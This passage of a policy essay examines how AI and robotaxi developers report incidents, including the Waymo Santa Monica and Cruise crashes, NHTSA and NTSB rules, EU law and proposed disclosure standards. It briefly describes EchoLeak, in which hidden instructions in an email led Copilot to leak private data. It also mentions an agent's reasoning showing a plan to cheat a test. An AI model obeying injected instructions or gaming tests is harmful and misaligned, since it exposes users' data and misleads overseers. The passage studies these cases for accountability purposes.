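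The European Union's July amendment to the AI Act made these risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. Google's AI Overviews are an obvious candidate for such an examination.

### Which public claims would these reports have tested?

| Required document | Cause | Evidence for it | Earlier similar events | Basis of any comparison |
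|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash report | no | no | no | no |
| NHTSA recall notice | yes | partly, in the chronology | yes | no |
| California collision report | no | no | no | no |
| AI Act, Article 73 | after an investigation | not specified | not specified | no |
| AI Act, Article 55, under the code | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | no | no | no | no |
| Digital Services Act assessment | in general terms | kept for officials | not specified | no |

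The crash reports are much better at exposing false statements of fact than statements that are accurate but selective. An honest narrative in a crash report would have contradicted Cruise's claim that its car had come to a complete stop. But Waymo could truthfully report the Santa Monica crash without mentioning its modelled driver. NHTSA asked about Waymo's simulations only because it had opened an investigation.

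The last column of the table lists no duties, even though some companies make the comparison a main part of their defence. These rules would not have required Waymo to publish the response time behind its 14 mph estimate, or Google to give an accuracy rate alongside its "one in 7 million" figure. They also would not have applied to Amazon's "user error, not AI" statement, because none of the AI laws in the table covers a coding agent that interrupts a cloud service without causing one of the listed harms.

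NHTSA describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning mechanism that is not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It has declined to require companies to report mileage, though it can request the figures during an investigation. Outsiders who want to check a company's crash rate therefore depend on the company to disclose its mileage voluntarily, as Waymo does. In June 2025, NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many minor collisions, so a fall in reported crashes after that date doesn't necessarily mean that the cars improved.

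### The NTSB's party system

The NTSB determines an accident's probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine a company or order a recall. Its rules describe an investigation as fact-finding, with no opposing sides and no ruling on anyone's rights or liability. Federal law also bars the use of the board's final report in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its staff's factual reports.

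The NTSB needs help from the companies it investigates, because few outsiders can interpret a self-driving car's logs. It can therefore make a company a party to the investigation. The company supplies engineers, who work under the board's lead investigator. It can't send lawyers or insurers to represent it. At the end it may propose findings, but it doesn't take part in the board's analysis or in deciding the cause.

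In return, a party must leave the release of investigative information to the NTSB. Tesla broke this rule in 2018, and Boeing broke it in June 2024, when one of its executives talked to reporters about the investigation into a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation. It also objected that Boeing had portrayed the work as a search for the employee responsible, when the board was looking for a probable cause and not for somebody to blame.

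This separation is imperfect, since readers can easily take a "probable cause" as blame. When the NTSB named the Uber safety operator's inattention as the probable cause in Tempe, many readers probably concluded that the crash was her fault, even though the board also criticised Uber. But the rule does stop a company from choosing which facts the public hears first. If Waymo had been a party when it wrote its statement about Santa Monica, it would probably have had to leave the 6 mph figure to the investigators.

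The public may learn little about what caused a crash until the investigation ends, and the NTSB took more than a year and a half to finish each of its investigations into the 2018 crashes in Tempe and Mountain View. It can publish preliminary findings sooner, as it did within six weeks in Santa Monica, but these contain little about causes. The NTSB also investigates only a small share of road crashes, and no equivalent agency investigates chatbots or recommender systems.

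### The dispute over burden and secrecy

NHTSA estimates that companies will file 9,574 crash reports and updates a year and spend about two hours on each, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. The total of 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous approval, is roughly the work of ten full-time employees spread over about 110 companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, was among those who questioned the estimates. It also wanted five business days for urgent reports instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused because companies can file early and correct a report later.

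Companies have a stronger case against reporting causes, because they couldn't investigate every minor collision as thoroughly as Cruise's lawyers investigated the San Francisco crash, and they would often be wrong if they had to name a cause within five days. But regulators could require full explanations of only the worst events. If NHTSA required 200 hours of analysis for one report in 100, the total reporting work would double but still need only about 20 full-time employees across the industry.

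Companies can reasonably argue for secrecy on the grounds that software versions and design domains reveal their plans to competitors, and that an early account of an incident may contain a mistake the other side could use in a lawsuit. The European Commission has tried to ease the legal concern by making clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. That may encourage candour with officials, but a company could still worry about how a jury would read the same report.

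The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Consumer Reports and the Texas and Virginia transport departments were among those who raised concerns about redactions or about whether the public reports are accurate and complete. When NHTSA announced the current order, Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the reporting program but criticised the order for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting.

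NHTSA replied to the 2026 comments that the law prevents it from sharing confidential business information even with state governments. It looks for missing reports by checking police records, news stories and complaints, but it rejected independent verification of each report because that would delay the first warning. Delay is a fair reason not to verify reports in the first five days, but it doesn't explain why nobody should verify a serious report a few months later.

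The agency's case against collecting mileage is weaker. A robotaxi company already knows how far its cars drive, so it could easily report a monthly total. Carmakers may find it harder to count the miles that customers drive with an assistance system switched on, and NHTSA could leave those miles out at first. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give it a chance to reconsider. Without that regulation, the current reporting duty ends in April 2028.

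## What would make an incident statement informative?

An informative incident statement gives readers enough detail to check a company's explanation rather than take it on trust. Published formats for AI incident reports cover most of what a developer should disclose about the event itself, but they have no fields for comparisons with things that did not happen. The requirements for such comparisons are therefore mostly inferred from cases such as Waymo's crash in Santa Monica, and nobody has tested them.

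### What existing formats cover

The simplest standard comes from the AI Incident Database, which defines a response as an account of what happened, why, and what the company is doing about it. Both of the database's examples fell short on prevention. One was Knightscope's report. The other was Facebook's response to a political network that had used AI-generated faces, which listed exactly how many accounts, pages and groups Facebook had removed but not how it would stop the next network. The editors accepted both as responses, so a company can meet the definition without telling other developers how to avoid the same failure.

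The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a longer format. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) gathered 88 possible items from four existing resources and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the reporter's identity, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The system's version, the date and the actions taken are optional. Making them optional suits a form open to anyone, because a bystander can't know which software a car was running. A developer can know all three, so its own statements should always include them.

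The OECD's form also lets a reporter select more than one relation between the system and the incident, including "contributing factor" and "human error". Amazon, which blamed its Kiro outage on user error and "not AI", could have selected both on this form.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's framework with two others and proposes its own template. The template has one field for what the system observably did and another for suspected causes. Reporters mark dates and figures, such as the number of people affected, as known, estimated or unknown. If Waymo had labelled its figures this way, readers would have seen at once that 17 mph was a measurement and 14 mph an estimate.

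The template also has a field for the date when somebody first detected the incident. A developer should also say who detected it, because the developer's own monitoring may have missed the failure. Hugging Face, for example, detected the break-in before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

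*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors include the agent's training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are observable lapses in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

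They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The email was a contextual factor, the failure to filter it was a system factor, and Copilot's compliance with the instructions was a cognitive error. A developer that has to consider all three kinds is less likely to explain the incident only by what the attacker did.

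*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries and recommends collecting near misses as well as harm. In one hospital study it cites, 82% of the reported incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures are similar, a developer that counts only harmful incidents ignores most of the evidence.

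### Lessons from aviation and software

Aircraft accident investigations follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international civil aviation. Their sole objective is to help prevent future accidents, according to *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an explainer from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO. Courts and regulators can still assign blame or liability, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) keeps their proceedings separate from the investigation.

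Investigators also work to a schedule, which IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) summarises. They should publish preliminary facts within 30 days if an accident attracts a lot of public attention, and a final report within 12 months if possible. If they need longer, they issue an interim statement on each anniversary. The final report has separate parts for facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations, so a reader can accept the facts but reject the analysis.

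Developers could copy the schedule. If a company has promised an update on day 30, a change to its account looks routine. Its leaders then have less reason to fear, as Cruise's leaders did, that a correction will damage their credibility.

The countries involved in an investigation can comment on the draft report, and investigators should append any comments they reject. A developer could do the same for the people its system hurt. Knightscope could have included the mother's statement that its robot kept moving, and it would have lost little, since she had already told a television station.

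However, a developer explaining its own failure lacks the independence of an aviation investigation, which Annex 13 requires to be run by an authority free from interference. Detailed official reports also make broader learning possible. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study that identified 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational or cultural, from reports about Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. They note that such reports don't exist for most AI incidents.

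Software engineers have a tradition of writing "blameless" postmortems about their own failures. The writer assumes that colleagues acted reasonably given what they knew, and asks why an ordinary mistake could do so much damage. OpenAI's second post on sycophancy and Anthropic's post on its three bugs largely follow this pattern. The convention protects individual employees, but it doesn't have to protect the company. Amazon could leave its engineer unnamed and still explain who had made the permissions too broad.

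The sample postmortem in Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) includes the impact, timeline, root causes and repairs, with a person responsible for each repair. It also has a section on where the team got lucky. Describing that luck is a downward counterfactual, but it exposes a weakness. After the Cruise crash, for example, the car stopped dragging the woman only because its software registered a wheel malfunction. An engineer who reads that learns that nothing in the car was designed to stop it in this situation, which is much more useful than learning that a human driver would have done worse.

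### Requirements for each kind of claim

The table lists what a statement needs and where each requirement comes from. "Inferred" means no format described here includes the requirement in this form.

| Claim | The statement should give | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Any | What happened, why, and what the developer is doing | AI Incident Database |
| Any | The software version | Perset and colleagues (optional); Ezell and colleagues |
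| Any | Labels for known, estimated and unknown facts | Sidhu and colleagues |
| Any | Dated corrections and the date of the next update | Sidhu and colleagues for linked, dated reports; the rest inferred from aviation |
| Any | The injured person's account, if it differs | Inferred from aviation |
| Counterfactual | What changed, from what moment, and what was held fixed | Inferred from causal modelling |
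| Counterfactual | The model's version and a range for the result | Inferred from Santa Monica |
| Counterfactual | At least one upward counterfactual about the developer's own system | Inferred from research on pilots |
| Edge case | How often the situation arises, and over how much use | Inferred from Google's and Microsoft's statements |
| Edge case | Earlier occurrences, including near misses | EU code of practice; Wei and Heim |
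| Edge case | Whether the developer knew of the hazard | Sidhu and colleagues ("known limitations"), extended |
| Baseline | Exposure and a matched comparison group | Inferred from the robotaxi studies |
| Baseline | A measure chosen before the incident | Inferred from preregistration in science |

A complete counterfactual can fit in one sentence. Waymo might have written, "If an attentive driver had taken over at the same speed and position when the girl became visible, version 3 of our model estimates an impact between 11 and 16 mph." The version number is invented, and the range comes from varying the driver's response time by about a tenth of a second either way. Waymo could produce a better range by having several engineers independently mark when the girl became visible, then running the model for each answer with a realistic spread of response times.

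The upward counterfactual should be the smallest change within the developer's control that would have prevented the harm or greatly reduced it. Without this rule, a developer could pick a useless one, such as that Waymo's car would not have hit the girl if it had stayed in the depot. In the Cruise dragging incident, the smallest change was keeping the car stationary after the first impact, and in the Santa Monica collision it may have been a slightly slower approach.

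A developer that calls a failure an edge case needs a rule for how broadly to define the situation. One workable rule is to group all situations that the same repair would fix. If slowing down beside queues of cars would protect any child who steps out from one, Waymo should count every such case, not only those outside schools.

A count of zero also leaves the true rate uncertain. If something has not happened in n independent tries, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Knightscope's 25,000 miles without a reported incident were therefore compatible with one incident about every 8,300 miles, even if people had reported every incident.

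Companies can quote baselines selectively. Suppose a company tracks 20 independent measures and is no better than its competitors on any of them. If each measure has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will, and the company can quote that one after a failure. Companies can avoid this by publishing the same measures on a fixed schedule and citing the latest edition.

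Waymo comes close to this with its regularly updated crash comparison. The measure also has to include the kind of event that happened, and Waymo's injury figures did not include its school bus violations.

A developer won't have all of this within a few days. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters should be asked only for what they can reasonably provide in a first report, and for detailed causes later. By the same logic, a first statement could describe the event, label the cause "unknown", and leave out comparisons until the developer can support them.

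### What the public, regulators and researchers should see

Some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish. Ezell and colleagues propose that reports on agent incidents include redacted logs and the exact system version, and that developers keep complete records for investigators who ask for them. The table extends this division to other systems and adds a column for vetted researchers. A regulator should approve these researchers, as under the EU's Digital Services Act, because a developer that chose its own reviewers could avoid critical ones.

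| System | Public | Regulators | Vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Video with faces blurred, and the car's speed, from well before the emergency until the car is parked | Full sensor logs, maps and simulation settings | The driver model and its inputs, to rerun with other approach speeds |
| Chatbot or agent | Standing instructions, number of people affected and a redacted log | Full logs, including the model's written reasoning, and a record of recent changes | Pseudonymised logs and secure access to the version that failed |
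| Recommender | Dates of the error, total views and how they were spread across users | All ranking changes around that time | What the system showed people and which candidates it left out |

Researchers gain the most from being able to rerun the analysis behind a statement. A regulator can use the logs to check that Waymo's car was travelling at 17 mph, but a researcher needs the driver model to find out whether a human who approached at 14 mph would have stopped.

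The written reasoning of a chatbot or agent may show that it planned to cheat a test, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. A developer that quotes it as an explanation should label it as an estimate.

These records must also be kept until somebody asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. Tracing the faults in Claude Code took about six weeks, so under a 30-day rule the earliest logs could have been deleted before the work was finished. Ezell and colleagues recommend extending the period when an incident needs investigation. That works only if the developer notices the incident before the logs are deleted, so developers should also start keeping logs for longer once complaints rise.

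### The Santa Monica statement, rewritten

The version below uses public facts. The italics mark what only Waymo could supply.

> On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., our driverless car hit a nine-year-old girl near a Santa Monica school during drop-off. She reported minor injuries. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. Its top speed in the 15-mph zone was *speed*. The girl crossed between queuing cars, and our car braked to under 6 mph (*range*) before hitting her. Using our model (*name, version*), we estimate that an attentive driver who started at our car's speed and responded in *seconds* would have hit her at 14 mph (*range*). This estimate doesn't test whether our car should have approached more slowly. From 15 mph, it would probably have stopped before reaching her. This is our second reported contact with a child in *number*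 trips past schools at drop-off. We have changed *what*. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. We will next update this statement on *date*.

The NTSB reported the approach speed, speed limits, queue and injuries. The drop-off time comes from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation. The 6 and 14 mph figures are Waymo's. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo and a child.

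Two sentences are inferences. Waymo has not confirmed which model it used, but its published method starts the human at the robotaxi's speed. The 15 mph result comes from the simplified braking calculation, which Waymo could replace with a proper simulation.

Waymo's statement has roughly 280 words and the rewritten statement is about half as long, so Waymo had room for these facts. Waymo used some of its words to describe its commitment to road safety and its mission to be "the world's most trusted driver". The rewritten statement isn't worse for the company in every way, since it includes the 25-mph limit, which Waymo left out.

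Waymo probably can't publish this version now without the NTSB's agreement, because by 3 March it was a party to the board's investigation. It could still post a dated note explaining why it can't add to its account, and fill in the blanks when the investigation ends.

### Would candour lose lawsuits?

Plaintiffs could quote an upward counterfactual in court, and the law gives developers only partial protection. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, partly to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. Many federal courts hold that the rule protects the repair but not the investigation that led to it. So if Waymo's cars now slowed down beside school queues, that change would usually be better protected than an internal finding that the car should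 have slowed in January.

The rule also lets a plaintiff use a repair to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes this. A company that insists in court that a crash was unavoidable may therefore make it easier for the plaintiff to mention the repair. State courts have their own rules. California's supreme court held in 1974, in *Ault v. International Harvester*, that the state's version doesn't apply to strict liability claims over defective products.

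Other industries usually address this problem by protecting the report itself. The best-known example in aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of dangerous events from pilots and others. NASA runs it, removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports for enforcement. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received over two million reports since 1975. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents.

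The aviation model doesn't always work in other industries. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim think AI may be more like rail than aviation, because developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical information. The aviation system also protects individuals who report in confidence, so its success is little evidence of whether a company would publish a candid statement under its own name.

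A narrower protection might work better. Legislators could stop plaintiffs from using a published upward counterfactual as an admission of fault, but still let them use the facts, logs and video behind it. The developer would not lose a lawsuit merely for writing "a slower approach would have prevented this", and the injured person would keep the evidence needed to prove it. No industry that Wei and Heim describe has tried exactly this.

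Any protection should come with a duty to keep records. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms worried about litigation may deliberately document less, which would leave even a cooperative investigator with few records to examine.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers can reasonably keep source code and detailed maps from competitors, and the usual solution is to show these to regulators in confidence. But much of what this standard requires is not secret. Waymo has already published its method for modelling human drivers, so naming the version and response time it used in Santa Monica would reveal little. Google could state the accuracy of its AI Overviews without explaining how they work.

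Exemptions for secrecy should be narrow. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a study in which complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A similar loophole could open if a developer could withhold a whole explanation because one sentence mentioned proprietary software. Requiring the developer to list what it has withheld, and why, would make this easier to spot.

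Privacy is a stronger objection, particularly when the victim is a child or a chatbot's logs contain somebody's most personal conversations. Developers can blur faces, remove names and publish only the relevant part of a log, but attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised data, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. The most sensitive records should therefore go only to regulators and vetted researchers, under secure conditions.

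Privacy doesn't excuse leaving out what happened, such as the dragging that Cruise omitted. The injured person or their family should decide whether the developer publishes identifying details, because it is their privacy.

Developers can address security concerns by delaying disclosure. Software companies commonly ask researchers to keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it, and publish it afterward. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, after researchers reported it privately. However, Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories omitted the information needed to determine how and why Copilot had complied, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the fix was adequate.

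Delaying disclosure until a problem is fixed works less well for AI than for ordinary software. Wei and Heim explain that engineers can patch a security flaw, but failures of AI models are probabilistic and harder to remove from the model itself. A developer waiting for a complete repair might never publish. A fixed deadline, such as 90 days, would avoid this, with extensions only if a regulator agrees that publication would help attackers. Dates, version numbers and the number of people affected rarely help attackers, so developers can usually publish these at once.

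### When candour costs more than silence

A company that publishes a detailed account gives journalists, regulators and plaintiffs more to criticise than one that publishes nothing. Anthropic's figure of 16% for its worst hour is easy to put in a headline, while a rival with a worse fault and no postmortem would escape the comparison. Richards and colleagues found that few companies volunteer an account, and this may help explain why.

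Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by penalizing silence. Evidence from other industries suggests that compulsory reporting can work. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly by deterring careless practices. Another analysis they cite estimates that 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database come from device manufacturers that have to file them.

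Compulsory rules have to be precise. When NHTSA's requirements for documents about safety defects were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers, and one later issued a recall for the problem it had denied. A rule that developers must "explain the cause" would encourage the same behaviour, whereas it is easy to check whether a statement includes a software version, a range and an exposure figure.

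Requiring precision can lead to empty compliance. Xiao and colleagues cite New York City's law on AI in hiring, which requires employers to publish audits but not to act on them. Critics say companies can satisfy the law with superficial results. A developer could likewise offer a trivial upward counterfactual or a range too wide to be informative.

Random checks would discourage this without requiring regulators to verify every statement. If a regulator examined one statement in ten, a developer that published eight a year would have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being checked at least once that year. The regulator could ask for the records behind each figure and publish what it found next to the original statement. A candid company would then have outside confirmation that its account was accurate, which a silent competitor would lack.
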